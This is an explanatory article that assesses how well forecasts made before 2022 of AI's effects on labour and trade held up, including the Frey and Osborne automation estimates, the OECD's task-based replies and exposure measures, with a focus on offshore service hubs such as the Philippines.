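# How well pre-2022 forecasts of AI's effects on trade and labor held up

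## The forecasts, the terms and how a forecast can be scored

Between about 2015 and 2021, economists, international organisations and consultancies published forecasts of how artificial intelligence (AI) would affect jobs and trade. Some thought machines could take over nearly half of all jobs. Others expected educated office workers to be affected most. There were also forecasts that office work would be traded across borders as easily as goods, and that automation would hurt the countries that already exported such work. Enough time has passed to check many of these forecasts.

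Two of the forecasts concerned Philippine call-centre workers. On 7 July 2016 the International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency for work, released a study of five Southeast Asian countries that put 89 percent of Philippine call-centre employees at high risk of automation. A day earlier, domain-b's *Automation to reduce about 14% of IT sector jobs in India* (2016) had reported on *Automation Impact*, a forecast by HfS Research, a consultancy that follows the outsourcing industry. HfS expected India to lose 14 percent of its outsourcing workforce by 2021 and the Philippines to gain 8 percent. It expected the Philippine gain mainly because so many Filipinos in the industry talked to customers on the phone, the work that the ILO marked as most at risk.

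Offshoring means moving work to another country, inside the same firm or through a contractor. An offshore service hub is a country or city, such as Manila, whose economy relies on selling office, software or call-centre work abroad. People in the industry call it IT-BPM (information technology and business process management), and its non-software part is usually called BPO (business process outsourcing). HfS Research counted about 15 million workers in the industry worldwide in 2015, including about 3.5 million in India and 1 million in the Philippines. Hubs let poorer countries earn foreign currency without first building factories. Forecasts for these hubs conflict because cheaper communication brings them more work while better software takes work away.

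The software in question was fairly limited until 2022. HfS mainly had in mind robotic process automation, programs that record a clerk's steps through a routine task and replay them. Large language models (LLMs), AI systems trained on text that write, translate, code and answer questions, came into wide public use with ChatGPT in November 2022. Their abilities closely match the services the hubs sell. ChatGPT's release also divides the forecasts by horizon, the date by which the predicted outcome should happen. The HfS horizon ended in 2021, so ChatGPT's effects don't count for or against that forecast.

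### Four kinds of statement

The press reported nearly all of this work as prediction, though it was often something else. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) sorted statements about future AI into dated outcomes, conditional scenarios, plans, and general claims about the field. The literature on jobs and trade needs slightly different categories, because it contains few plans and its most famous number is an estimate of what machines could do.

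The HfS forecast gives a number of jobs in a particular country by 2021, so anyone with the employment figures can check its direction, size and timing. HfS ran three scenarios for the worldwide industry, ranging from a continuation of existing automation to an aggressive increase. HfS Research's *Digital labor will trim 1.4 million global services jobs by 2021* gives the middle scenario, a net loss of 9 percent, as the likely outcome. That choice made it a forecast, since three unranked scenarios would have been very hard to contradict.

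A model scenario describes what would follow if its assumptions held. The World Trade Organization (WTO) published a well-known one in 2018. According to eTrade for all's *World Trade Report 2018 highlights transformative impact of digital technologies on trade* (2018), the WTO projected that services would grow from 21 percent of world trade in 2016 to 25 percent in 2030, and that digitalisation, falling trade costs and heavier use of services would together add about 2 percentage points a year to trade growth.

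The WTO economists Bekkers, Koopman and Teh explain how they produced such forecasts in *Long run trends in international trade. The impact of new technologies*. They first built a baseline, a projection without the new technologies. They took economic growth from International Monetary Fund and OECD projections and population from the United Nations, then used their model to calculate the productivity growth that would produce those figures. Next, they changed the model's inputs to represent e-commerce, robots, AI and 3D printing, and compared the results with the baseline. They represented AI mainly as a shift towards more capital and less labour in production.

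A scenario like this can fail because its assumptions do not come true, or because the model draws the wrong result from true assumptions. Statisticians can look up the 25 percent share in 2030, but they cannot directly measure the extra 2 points a year, because nobody will observe a 2030 without digitalisation. The results also depend heavily on the inputs. When Bekkers and Teh, in *Potential Economic Effects of a Global Trade Conflict*, used the WTO's model to simulate a tariff war starting in 2019, world trade in 2022 came out about 17 percent below the baseline. The two results do not contradict each other, because they start from different assumptions.

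Exposure estimates have caused the most confusion. Exposure is the share of an occupation's tasks that a technology could do or help with, and it doesn't determine whether anyone loses a job. Frey and Osborne (2013), in *The Future of Employment*, rated 702 American occupations and put about 47 percent of US employment at risk. Five years later they protested that the study "wasn't even a prediction". Osborne and Frey (2018), in *Automation and the future of work*, explained that they had estimated what computers could technically take over, not how much or how quickly firms would automate. This describes their method fairly but is slightly self-serving, because the 2013 paper did suggest a horizon of a decade or two, and readers don't take "at risk" as a neutral phrase.

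The ILO's 2016 study followed the same approach, in which "high risk" means an estimated probability of automation above 70 percent. DW, the German broadcaster, quoted the agency's statement that mass displacement (workers losing jobs, or not being hired, because a machine does the work) "is not imminent". In the same statement, the agency less cautiously described 56 percent of salaried employment in the five countries as at risk of displacement within a couple of decades. IBTimes UK's *Millions of south-east Asian jobs could be taken over by robots* reported that more than half of workers there could lose their jobs in the next 20 years.

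An exposure estimate is wrong if machines turn out unable to do the tasks it rates as exposed, or if they do the other tasks just as well. Whether call centres stay busy or close does not show whether an estimate was right, because many other things affect them. The fairest check compares occupations rated as exposed with others in the same place and period.

Two exposure figures may not measure the same thing. In April 2026 the ILO specialists Phu Huynh, who had co-written the 2016 study, and Felix Weidenkaff published a new estimate for Southeast Asia. According to The Global Filipino Magazine's *Philippines among ASEAN countries most affected by AI at work, report finds*, they estimated that 21 to 28 percent of jobs in selected countries were exposed to generative AI, the family of systems that includes LLMs, and that only 3 to 4 percent in countries such as the Philippines were at greater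 risk of outright replacement. These figures are far below the 2016 study's 56 percent, partly because the earlier figure covered every kind of automation, including robots in garment factories.

The remaining type of forecast is the thought experiment, and the best example is *Globotics and Development* (Baldwin and Forslid, 2023), a short version of a 2020 working paper. Baldwin and Forslid suppose that digital technology makes factories nearly jobless but does little to reduce the labour that services need. They also suppose that it makes services cheap to sell across borders, which raises their tradability, meaning whether a producer in one country can sell a service to a customer in another. Companies in rich countries would then hire telemigrants, Baldwin's word for people in one country working remotely in offices in another, and poor countries would develop the way India has. Baldwin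 and Forslid call the premise extreme and their conjectures "unprovable since they concern the future".

Such a forecast can still be tested. Armstrong and colleagues advise taking the most reasonable version that facts could contradict, without exaggerating or weakening it, and then looking for its underlying assumptions. Here the crucial assumption, which is easy to see, is that technology barely reduces the labour in services. In Baldwin and Forslid's model, a firm buys from abroad when the saving in production cost exceeds the cost of distance, and that saving shrinks as wages become a smaller part of total cost. So if AI starts doing much of the work itself, the same reasoning predicts less trade in services, and the forecast could be wrong even if its logic is sound.

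### Five tests

In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) complain that forecasters of advanced AI have no body of resolved forecasts to learn from. Forecasts about jobs and trade made from 2015 to 2021 partly fill this gap, because many of their target dates have arrived or are close. They can be scored on five tests.

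Direction is the first and easiest thing to score, meaning whether jobs or trade moved the way the forecaster expected. Size is harder to score because the outcome should be compared with the baseline. An industry whose growth slows from 10 percent a year to 3 percent is still growing, but it has fallen below its earlier trend.

Whether a forecast got the date right depends on what the date refers to. Sarma and colleagues distinguish between when a machine can do something, when organisations use it, and when society changes as a result. They cite a 2023 survey of AI researchers in which the median date for machines outperforming humans at every task was 2047, while the median for the full automation of labour was 2116. A forecaster can therefore be right about when machines become capable of a job and wrong by decades about when they replace the people doing it.

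A forecast can also be scored on whether it correctly identified which workers would gain or lose. HfS expected low-skilled workers to bear the losses and better-skilled ones to gain. A forecast that had the right total but the wrong workers would have been of little use to a labour ministry planning around it.

The last test is whether the change happened for the reason the forecast gave. Suppose a forecaster predicted that chatbots would reduce call-centre jobs in the Philippines, but the jobs were lost because the United States restricted offshore calls. The forecast would be right about the direction of the change and perhaps its size, but it would be no guide to the next decade.

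Few forecasts can be scored on all five criteria. An exposure estimate without a date cannot be scored on timing, and a thought experiment can be scored mostly on direction and cause. This is a reason to give such forecasts less credit when they turn out right, because they could have been wrong in fewer ways.

### The jobs identity

One line of arithmetic covers most of what the forecasters disagreed about:

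jobs at the end = jobs at the start × (1 + growth in demand) × (1 − share of work machines can do × share of that work where firms use them)

This is an accounting identity, true by definition, so no forecast can refute it. Forecasters disagree only about what to put into it. Exposure estimates concern the share of work that machines can do. Adoption is the share of that work for which firms use the machines. Forecasters before 2022 often left adoption out or guessed it, but the ILO (2026) now treats it separately from exposure in its brief on Southeast Asia. Baldwin and Forslid's argument concerns foreign demand for a poorer country's services. HfS used nearly the whole identity, with a growth rate for each class of worker and the likely extent, probability and timing of automation for that class.

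In an invented example, a hub starts with 3.5 million jobs. Machines can do 30 percent of the work, and firms use them for half of that, so automation cuts the labour needed per unit of output by 15 percent. Meanwhile, demand grows by 60 percent. The hub ends with 3.5 × 1.6 × 0.85 = 4.76 million jobs.

Employment has risen by more than a third, but the hub still has 840,000 fewer jobs than the 5.6 million it would have had without automation. The headcount alone does not show this loss. The economist J.C. Punongbayan makes the same point about the real Philippine industry in The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026). He argues that employment totals, which were still rising in 2025, do not isolate AI's effect, since hiring might have been stronger without it.

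To cancel a 15 percent saving in labour, demand has to grow by 1 ÷ 0.85 − 1, or about 18 percent. Over five years that is a little over 3 percent a year, which is slow growth for a healthy outsourcing industry. If firms used machines for all of the automatable 30 percent of the work, demand would have to grow by 43 percent. If machines could do 60 percent of the work and every firm used them, it would have to grow by 150 percent. A forecaster could therefore consistently be relaxed about modest automation and alarmed about extensive automation.

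The 15 percent in the example is close to a measured effect. Punongbayan cites a 2025 study in which AI assistance raised the number of customer problems that support workers resolved per hour by 15 percent, which means about 13 percent less labour per problem.

Demand in this identity means the volume of work, which revenue measures poorly. If AI halves the price of a translated page and customers order twice as many pages, demand doubles but revenue stays the same. The terms also affect one another. Automation lowers prices, and lower prices can bring in new customers, so AI may also have caused some of the growth in demand. The identity can therefore show that demand grew faster than automation without explaining why.

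### What else moved the outcomes

Other large events hit the same industries in the same years, and most of them worked through demand.

The pandemic interrupted trade in 2020 and then pushed much office work online within weeks, so companies learned to manage people they never met. In the short run, this shift probably did more than any software to make work tradable across borders. The pandemic also increased trade in digitally delivered services, which are sold across borders over computer networks, for reasons that had little to do with AI.

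Software and outsourcing firms then hired heavily in 2021 and 2022 to meet the pandemic's demand for digital services. ChatGPT appeared when headcounts were near a peak, so a comparison of headcounts that begins in 2022 will tend to show a decline regardless of AI's effect.

Central banks raised interest rates sharply in 2022 and 2023. Borrowing became more expensive, and clients put off technology projects just as they were first trying out LLMs.

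Tariffs and other trade barriers are the last major confounder. Third World Network reported that in April 2018 Roberto Azevêdo, then head of the WTO, stressed to reporters that the WTO's trade forecasts did not account for a dramatic escalation of restrictions. Restrictions then escalated, first between the United States and China and more broadly from 2025. Tariffs apply to goods, but governments have begun to consider restrictions on services too. Punongbayan points to the proposed Keep Call Centers in America Bill and to plans at the US Federal Communications Commission to encourage reshoring, which means bringing work back to the country of the customer or parent firm. Clients may postpone expanding in Manila before any such rule takes effect, and that delay would look the same as automation in the employment figures.

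Comparing more exposed occupations with less exposed ones in the same country and months removes some of the effect of shocks such as recessions and tariffs, because they hit both groups. Some of the effect remains when a shock hits one group harder. Software jobs are among the most exposed to LLMs and also among the most sensitive to interest rates, so either LLMs or interest rates could explain a fall in software hiring in 2023.

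## The view that nearly half of all jobs could be automated

In September 2013 two Oxford researchers, the economist Carl Benedikt Frey and the machine-learning specialist Michael Osborne, finished the working paper that contained the period's most quoted number. A journal published the article online in September 2016, after other researchers had used its method to produce figures for Finland, Germany and the developing world.

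Economists had mostly assumed that computers could take over only routine tasks, which a programmer can spell out as rules. In 2004 two economists gave the left turn against oncoming traffic as an example of a task too complicated for rules. Six years later Google announced that it had modified several Toyotas to drive themselves. Frey and Osborne concluded that software no longer needed explicit rules, because it could find patterns in large amounts of data. Translation programs, for example, could learn from United Nations documents that people had already translated into six languages. They also cited a case study in which SmartAction, a seller of speech-recognition software, reported savings of 60 to 80 percent over an outsourced call centre.

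Frey and Osborne thought machines could do almost any task for which someone had collected enough data, unless the task ran into one of three engineering bottlenecks. Perception and manipulation means handling irregular objects in cluttered places, such as a private home. Creative intelligence means coming up with ideas that are both new and valuable, and the main difficulty is telling a computer what counts as valuable. Social intelligence covers negotiation, persuasion and care. Frey and Osborne thought that within a decade or two, machines were unlikely to replace people in work that depends heavily on these abilities.

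### From 70 judgements to 702 probabilities

The method came from research on offshoring. The economist Alan Blinder read descriptions of American occupations, scored each one for how easily its work could move abroad, and estimated that 22 to 29 percent of US jobs were or would become offshorable within a decade or two. Personal scores like these are hard to replicate. Other economists had calculated rankings from standard job statistics, but some of these put lawyers and judges among the easiest jobs to move abroad and data entry clerks among the hardest. Frey and Osborne used judgement for a few occupations and statistics for the rest.

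Their data came from O*NET, a US Department of Labor database that scores each occupation on a standard set of attributes. After merging some categories and dropping those without data, they had 702 occupations with about 138 million workers.

Frey and Osborne worked with a group of machine-learning researchers to label 70 occupations 1 for automatable or 0 for not, based on descriptions of their tasks. An occupation got a 1 only if they thought state-of-the-art equipment, given enough data, could do all of its tasks. They labelled only the occupations they felt surest about. Cashiers, file clerks and taxi drivers got a 1, while dentists, clergy and chief executives got a 0.

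To extend these labels to the other 632 occupations, they picked nine O*NET attributes that represent the bottlenecks. Finger dexterity, manual dexterity and cramped workspaces stand for perception and manipulation. Originality and fine arts stand for creativity. Social perceptiveness, negotiation, persuasion, and assisting and caring for others stand for social intelligence. O*NET uses examples to define low and high levels of most of these attributes. For instance, screwing in a light bulb takes a low level of manual dexterity and open-heart surgery takes a high level.

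They then fitted a Gaussian process classifier to the 70 labels. This statistical method uses the labels of occupations with similar scores to estimate how likely a new occupation is to deserve a 1. It allows for combined effects, such as an attribute that matters only when another is high. An occupation that resembles none of the 70 gets a probability near 0.5.

Frey and Osborne tested the classifier by training it on a random half of the labelled occupations and comparing its predictions with the labels of the other half. They did this a hundred times, with a different random split each time. Given one occupation labelled 1 and one labelled 0, the classifier ranked the first higher about 89 percent of the time. That is good accuracy, but the labels were Frey and Osborne's own opinions. They had no record of occupations that the new machines had already taken over, so the test could show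 only that their labels were consistent with the nine attributes. It also covered only the easier cases, since the harder occupations had no labels.

Frey and Osborne treated their own labels as noisy measurements and used the classifier's probabilities for every job, including those they had labelled. They had labelled waiters and waitresses 0, meaning not automatable, but the classifier gave the job a probability of 0.94. Surveyors were labelled 1, meaning automatable, and got 0.38. The 47 percent therefore includes every American waiter, although the people who assessed the job had judged that machines couldn't do it.

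The last step sorted the occupations into groups. Those scoring above 0.7 were high risk and held 47 percent of US employment, or about 65 million jobs. Those below 0.3 were low risk and held 33 percent. The 0.7 cut-off is arbitrary, and a slightly lower one would have raised the headline figure, since maids and delivery drivers scored 0.69 and janitors 0.66. Customer service representatives, the American workers closest to Manila's call-centre agents, scored 0.55 and were not in the high-risk group, while telemarketers had the highest score of all, 0.99.

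A score of 0.98 is the estimated probability that the occupation as a whole is automatable, not the share of its work that machines can do or the share of its workers they can replace. The 47 percent figure includes everyone in a high-risk occupation, whether its score was 0.71 or 0.99.

### What the 47 percent leaves out

Frey and Osborne estimated only technical potential, so they ignored wages, although firms have less reason to buy machines where labour is cheap. They also ignored regulation and public resistance, though they mentioned that the UK government had scrapped a £12.7 billion project for electronic patient records after doctors resisted it. They gave no dates for overcoming the bottlenecks. They considered only jobs that existed in 2010, so their estimate leaves out new occupations and growth in demand. In the jobs identity, they estimated only the share of work that machines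 can do, and did so crudely, because they counted each occupation either entirely or not at all.

Frey and Osborne still made some predictions. They suggested reading the probability scale as a rough timeline with two waves of automation. The first wave would replace most transport and logistics workers, most office support staff and many factory workers. The second would come after a slowdown, once engineers had solved the problems of creative and social intelligence. They also found that the probability of automation falls as wages and education rise. Computers had mostly replaced middle-income workers in earlier decades, but they expected the next machines to replace mainly low-paid and less educated workers. Their forecast period ends somewhere between 2023 and 2033.

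### The task-based reply

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich countries, commissioned the best-known reply, *The Risk of Automation for Jobs in OECD Countries* (2016). In it, Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn objected that Frey and Osborne had counted occupations, although machines take over tasks. People with the same job title often do quite different work.

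Arntz and colleagues used the Survey of Adult Skills (PIAAC), in which workers describe what they do at work. They first matched each American in the survey to Frey and Osborne's automation probabilities by occupation. Because PIAAC recorded only broad occupational groups, each worker got several candidate probabilities. They then used a regression to estimate how the probability varied with the tasks people reported and with characteristics such as education, income and firm size. They gave more weight to the candidates closest to the regression's prediction for each worker and ran it again, repeating this until the weights stopped changing. They could then use the final equation to estimate a probability for any worker in the survey, in any of 21 countries.

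Arntz and colleagues found that only 9 percent of American workers had an automation probability of 70 percent or above. The average for the 21 countries was also 9 percent, with a range from 6 percent in Korea and Estonia to 12 percent in Germany and Austria. An earlier study had applied Frey and Osborne's American probabilities to German occupations and got 59 percent. Frey and Osborne put most jobs near one end of the scale or the other, but far more workers fell in the middle once Arntz and colleagues took tasks into account. Workers who cooperated with colleagues or spent time influencing others had lower probabilities.

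Part of the drop from 47 to 9 percent is probably a statistical effect. A regression predicts the average score for people with similar answers, and averages are less extreme than individual scores, so fewer workers pass the 70 percent threshold even if machines are just as capable. Arntz and colleagues checked that their broad occupational groups did not cause this, since the same groups without any task information reproduced the two-ended pattern. But they couldn't fully separate real differences in tasks from the effect of averaging. They also relied on Frey and Osborne's 70 labels, so any errors in those labels about what machines could do carried over into the 9 percent.

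The OECD's next estimate, in Nedelkoska and Quintini's *Automation, skills use and training* (2018), was higher. They kept closer to Frey and Osborne's bottlenecks and used finer job categories. Quintini (2019) explains in conference slides of the same title that they worked from the Canadian part of the survey because it recorded occupations in much more detail. This gave them 4,656 individual observations, compared with Frey and Osborne's 70, according to the technology site GeekWire. IZA World of Labor (2018), which summarises labour research for policymakers, reports that they found 14 percent of jobs in 32 countries had a probability of automation above 70 percent. That was about 66 million workers, roughly as many as Frey and Osborne had put at high risk in the United States alone.

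A further 32 percent of jobs had a probability of automation between 50 and 70 percent. Together the two groups make up 46 percent of jobs, close to the Frey and Osborne estimate that the task-based studies were meant to correct. The comparison is a little unfair, since Frey and Osborne's total would also rise with a lower threshold. But the task-based studies mostly moved jobs from "high risk" to "will change a lot", and workers in the second category could still lose their jobs.

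### One bookkeeper, two methods

Frey and Osborne gave bookkeeping, accounting and auditing clerks a 0.98 probability of automation, which puts all American bookkeepers in the high-risk group. Nobody had labelled this occupation by hand, so the score came entirely from how closely its nine attributes resembled those of hand-labelled occupations.

Arntz and colleagues looked at the same occupation in a different American survey, one with detailed job codes. They found that only 24 percent of these clerks did their jobs without group work or face-to-face contact. The other 76 percent spent at least some time on tasks that Frey and Osborne themselves considered hard for machines. The 24 percent figure only illustrates how much people in one occupation differ, and is not a corrected estimate of risk.

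Suppose one bookkeeper enters invoices all day at a large company and rarely talks to anyone. Another works for a small building firm, entering invoices in the morning and spending the afternoon chasing late payers and explaining the accounts to the owner. Frey and Osborne would give both hypothetical bookkeepers a 0.98 probability of automation. The task-based regression might give the first 75 percent and the second 55 percent, so the second would drop out of the high-risk group even though both have the same job title and the same software is on the market.

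This is a more accurate description of the two jobs, but it is not obviously a better guide to how many bookkeepers will have work. Suppose a company has ten bookkeepers who each spend 60 percent of their time on invoices and 40 percent dealing with people, and that software takes over the invoices. The software can't do all of any bookkeeper's job, so a count of fully automatable jobs gives zero. But the company now has only enough work for four bookkeepers, so it can reorganise the remaining tasks and let six go. Employment depends on the share of work that machines can do, which neither method measures.

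Arntz and colleagues answered that workers shift to the tasks machines can't do, and that cheaper production brings in more customers. They cited research which found that computerisation created a net 11.6 million jobs in 27 European countries between 1999 and 2010. That is fairly good evidence about the computers of those years, but much weaker evidence about software that can also write to late payers and explain the accounts, because such software leaves the bookkeeper fewer tasks to shift to.

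In *A Future That Works* (2017), the McKinsey Global Institute, the research arm of the consultancy McKinsey, divided occupations into about 2,000 activities and judged whether already demonstrated technology could perform each one. It estimated that such technology could do about half of the activities that people are paid for, but that fewer than 5 percent of occupations consisted entirely of these activities. Both results can be true because many occupations mix activities that can be automated with others that can't. The first figure is often taken as support for Frey and Osborne's 47 percent, although it is a share of work and theirs is a share of workers. McKinsey separately considered when firms would adopt the technology, and expected adoption to take decades.

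### How others used the estimates

The World Bank's *World Development Report 2016* applied the occupational approach to poorer countries. In a chart in the overview, the Bank estimated that two-thirds of all jobs in the developing world were susceptible to automation "from a technological standpoint". According to the chart's title, lower wages and slower adoption moderate the effects, and the chart also shows an adjusted share for each country.

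Poorer countries probably had higher estimates than the United States because Frey and Osborne's probabilities are high for many jobs common in those countries, such as farm labourer (0.87), sewing machine operator (0.89) and street vendor (0.94). But these scores describe the American versions of those jobs. The estimates can also depend heavily on how occupations are coded. Frey and Osborne gave farmers and other agricultural managers a probability of 0.047, and a family working its own small plot could reasonably count as either farmers or farm labourers. In a mostly rural country, that choice could move a large part of the workforce from one end of the scale to the other.

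The World Bank's caveat about wages matters a great deal for offshore service hubs. An American company that already pays Philippine wages for its customer service saves less by switching to software than one that pays American wages. Frey and Osborne's figures don't account for wages, so they would be the same for both companies.

Other organisations kept some of these qualifications when they repeated the numbers. *Jobs and Automation* (2017), a graphic about Africa from the Washington think tank Brookings, kept the warning about slow adoption and showed the number of jobs with and without the delay. But it widened the claim, describing two-thirds of jobs as susceptible "both in Africa and elsewhere".

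The OECD's numbers changed in similar ways. Arntz and colleagues had warned readers not to treat the share of jobs at risk as a forecast of jobs lost. Two years later, an OECD policy brief (2018) summarised the new 14 percent estimate under a heading that began "While only one in seven jobs may be lost to automation". The Business Council of British Columbia's *Automation Trends Around the World* (2018) took a total of 210 million jobs at risk from the same research, more than three times the 66 million in the high-risk group. The larger figure is roughly what one gets by adding the 32 percent of jobs in the next risk group down. The OECD's *What happened to jobs at high risk of automation* (2021) compared the estimates with employment, which had grown in nearly all countries and occupations since 2012.

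### The World Economic Forum's job counts

The World Economic Forum, best known for its annual meeting in Davos, published numbers with dates attached. For its *Future of Jobs* reports it surveyed large employers about how they expected their workforces to change over the next few years, and scaled up the answers. Its estimates were:

| Published | Horizon | Jobs lost | Jobs created | Net change |
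|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2020 | 7.1 million | 2 million | −5.1 million |
| 2018 | 2022 | 75 million | 133 million | +58 million |
| 2020 | 2025 | 85 million | 97 million | +12 million |

Between its first and second reports, the Forum went from estimating a small net loss of jobs to a large net gain. The two estimates cover different things, so the change doesn't necessarily mean that employers had become more optimistic. The 2016 figure was for 15 major economies and included the effects of demographic and other non-technological changes. The 2018 figure was about work moving between people and machines, and the Forum scaled it up to a much larger workforce.

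Employers are a sensible group to ask because they make the decisions about hiring and automation that Frey and Osborne left out. They probably know their own plans for the next year or two quite well, but large companies can't report the plans of small firms or of firms that don't exist yet. Their forecasts may also conflict. If every company in an industry expects to gain customers from its rivals, they will all forecast growth, and some will be wrong.

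The job counts are the easiest of these forecasts to check because they give a direction, a size and a date. The net change is easier to check than the other columns because employment statistics show how many people work in an occupation but usually not why a job disappeared. The 2016 report also made a testable forecast about which workers would lose out, placing about two-thirds of the lost jobs in office and administrative work. Of the three forecasts, only the one for 2025 leaves much time for large language models to have had an effect, and the employers surveyed for it responded two years before ChatGPT came out.

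## The view that educated office workers were the most exposed

Frey and Osborne, the OECD and McKinsey all counted robots, ordinary software and AI together. Between 2017 and 2021 a few researchers tried to measure AI's effects separately. They mostly meant machine learning, software that finds patterns in data. Several of them concluded that AI would affect well-paid graduates more than cooks or cleaners, roughly the reverse of Frey and Osborne's ranking. They disagreed about clerks, who do much of the work that offshore service hubs sell.

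These researchers all started from O*NET, as Frey and Osborne had, but they assessed what AI could do in different ways. One team asked people to rate tasks, a doctoral student compared job descriptions with patents, and another team worked from a list of AI research areas.

### Rating tasks against a rubric

In *What Can Machines Learn, and What Does It Mean for Occupations*, Brynjolfsson, Mitchell and Rock (2018) scored tasks for "suitability for machine learning." Raters marked 23 statements about each task from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The criteria came from interviews with machine-learning experts, according to the Hoover Institution's *How Will Machine Learning Transform the Labor Market?* A task scores higher if, for example, plenty of data exists about it and both the actions taken and their results are measurable. It scores lower if it involves heavy physical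 work.

O*NET links about 18,000 tasks in 964 occupations to 2,069 more general work activities. Brynjolfsson and colleagues hired online workers to rate the activities, with ten people rating each one, according to the slides *Using Big Data to Understand the Workforce*. They averaged the median ratings to score each activity, applied those scores to the tasks, and averaged the task scores, weighted by importance, to score each occupation.

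Massage therapists scored lowest, at 2.78. Concierges and mechanical drafters tied for the highest score, 3.90, just ahead of undertakers. Half of all occupations scored between 3.40 and 3.50, so a slight change in the raters' opinions could move an occupation past hundreds of others. Scores for individual tasks varied more, from 2.38 to 4.48. Brynjolfsson and colleagues concluded that machine learning could do some tasks in most jobs but all the tasks in few, if any, and that firms would have to redesign jobs to benefit.

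Brynjolfsson and colleagues claimed only that machine learning would affect different workers from earlier automation. They did not find that educated workers were the most exposed. The correlation between an occupation's suitability score and its place in the wage ranking was −0.14, so lower-paid work was very slightly more suitable for machine learning.

### Matching patents to job descriptions

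Michael Webb, then a doctoral student at Stanford, wanted a measure of exposure that did not depend on anyone's opinion of what machines could do. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on the Labor Market* (2019), he used the overlap between the wording of patents and job descriptions.

Webb collected 16,400 AI patents by searching titles and abstracts for keywords such as "neural network". An algorithm extracted about 8,000 verb-object pairs from the titles, so that "Method for diagnosing diseases" became "diagnose disease", and Webb counted how often each pair occurred. He also extracted pairs from the tasks in O*NET. For example, a doctor's task of interpreting tests to diagnose a patient's condition gives "interpret test" and "diagnose condition". An occupation scored highly if its pairs were common in AI patents, with more weight on the tasks that its workers did often or that mattered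 most. Webb rescaled the scores so that the average occupation got zero and one point equalled one standard deviation.

Webb also ran the procedure on software and industrial robots, which had been around long enough for him to check the results. Occupations highly exposed to those technologies later lost jobs and pay. Frey and Osborne had no such check. Webb then used the size of those losses to predict the effects of AI.

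Policymakers mostly learned of this work through a Brookings report, *What Jobs Are Affected by AI?* (Muro, Whiton and Maxim, 2019), which combined Webb's scores with US employment data. Workers with a bachelor's degree had an average exposure of 0.21, compared with 0.04 for those with only a high school diploma. Exposure rose with pay up to about the 90th percentile and then fell, so chief executives appeared somewhat protected. Market research analysts scored 3.03, sales managers 2.77 and computer programmers 1.96, while restaurant cooks scored −1.37.

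The pattern is real but weaker than the report's subtitle, "Better-paid, better-educated workers face the most exposure", suggests. The gap in exposure between graduates and people who never finished high school was about a fifth of a standard deviation. The most exposed group was farming, fishing and forestry, at 1.48, and factory production workers scored 0.84. Only about 18 percent of American jobs, some 25 million, fell into the high-exposure group.

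Office and administrative support, the group closest to much of the work in Manila and Bangalore, scored −0.34, below the average for all jobs. The low score may reflect what inventors were patenting. The most common verbs in the patents were "recognize", "predict" and "detect", paired with objects such as images, faults and fraud. Few of the typical pairs had much to do with office tasks such as answering customers' letters. Word matching also gave some very similar jobs different scores. Web developers scored −0.07, two points below programmers, and dental assistants scored well below dental hygienists.

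### Linking AI applications to human abilities

The computer scientist Edward Felten and the business researchers Manav Raj and Robert Seamans published the remaining measure in several versions. In a 2017 draft, *Linking Advances in Artificial Intelligence to Skills, Occupations, and Industries*, they calculated how quickly AI had improved in each of 16 areas. They used records of AI systems' performance on standard tests kept by the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights non-profit. With help from computer science PhD students, they then linked the 16 areas to the 52 abilities that O*NET uses to describe jobs.

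Felten and colleagues ranked airline pilots, physicists and surgeons as the most affected occupations. They ranked telemarketers second from last, although Frey and Osborne had rated them the most automatable occupation in America. The rates of progress that Felten and colleagues used for different areas of AI probably help explain this. The slope for progress was 0.271 in video games but only 0.0127 in language modelling, the research area that led to LLMs. They set conversation and computer programming to zero because the records had little or no information on past progress in those areas.

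The version that most later researchers used is Felten, Raj and Seamans (2021), *Occupational, industry, and geographic exposure to artificial intelligence*. Felten and colleagues dropped the rates of progress and kept ten applications of AI, including image recognition, translation, speech recognition and language modelling. They asked online workers how closely each application related to each of the 52 abilities, and turned the answers into scores between 0 and 1. The rest is arithmetic:

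exposure of an ability = the sum of its ten relatedness scores

exposure of an occupation = sum of (ability exposure × level × importance) ÷ sum of (level × importance)

O*NET rates how much of an ability a job needs (level) and how much the ability matters to the job (importance). Felten and colleagues divided each rating by its maximum, 7 for level and 5 for importance, and multiplied the results to get the ability's weight. For chief executives, oral comprehension is rated 4.88 for level and 4.5 for importance, so its weight is 0.70 × 0.90, or 0.63. Static strength has a weight of zero for them.

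The invented example below uses only four abilities. Suppose that speech recognition, translation and language modelling each have a relatedness of 0.9 to oral comprehension, and that the scores for the other seven applications total 3.3. The exposure of oral comprehension is then 6 out of a possible 10. The numbers under each job are weights, calculated by multiplying each ability's level by its importance.

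| Ability | Exposure of the ability | Call-centre agent | Radiologist | Cleaner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oral comprehension | 6 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Inductive reasoning | 5 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Near vision | 4 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Trunk strength | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Sum of weights | | 1.0 | 1.6 | 1.0 |
| Weighted total | | 4.9 | 7.5 | 3.0 |
| Score (total ÷ weights) | | 4.9 | 4.7 | 3.0 |

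The radiologist has the highest total because the job draws heavily on more abilities. Dividing by the sum of the weights removes this advantage, and the call-centre agent then scores slightly higher. In the real data, the same adjustment moved surgeons from 3rd to 387th, because they need physical as well as mental abilities. Physicists, who rely mostly on mental abilities, stayed fairly high, at 61st.

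Felten and colleagues then standardised the scores, as Webb had. If these three jobs were the whole economy, the agent would score 0.8, the radiologist 0.6 and the cleaner −1.4. The cleaner's negative score means that the job is less exposed than average, not that AI would protect it.

The agent's score of 4.9 would be the same whether software answered the calls or suggested replies to the agent during them, because the online workers had judged whether an application was related to an ability, not whether it was good enough to replace a person.

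Felten and colleagues scored genetic counsellors, financial examiners and actuaries as the most exposed to AI, and dancers, fitness trainers and painters' helpers as the least. Most of the top 20 were white-collar jobs that require advanced degrees. Scores also depended on the other abilities a job uses. Mental abilities make up 80 percent of those used by both accountants and mathematical technicians, but accountants ranked at the 99th percentile and the technicians at the 68th. Accountants' remaining abilities are mostly sensory, such as vision, and these scored as more exposed than physical ones.

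### Where the rankings disagreed

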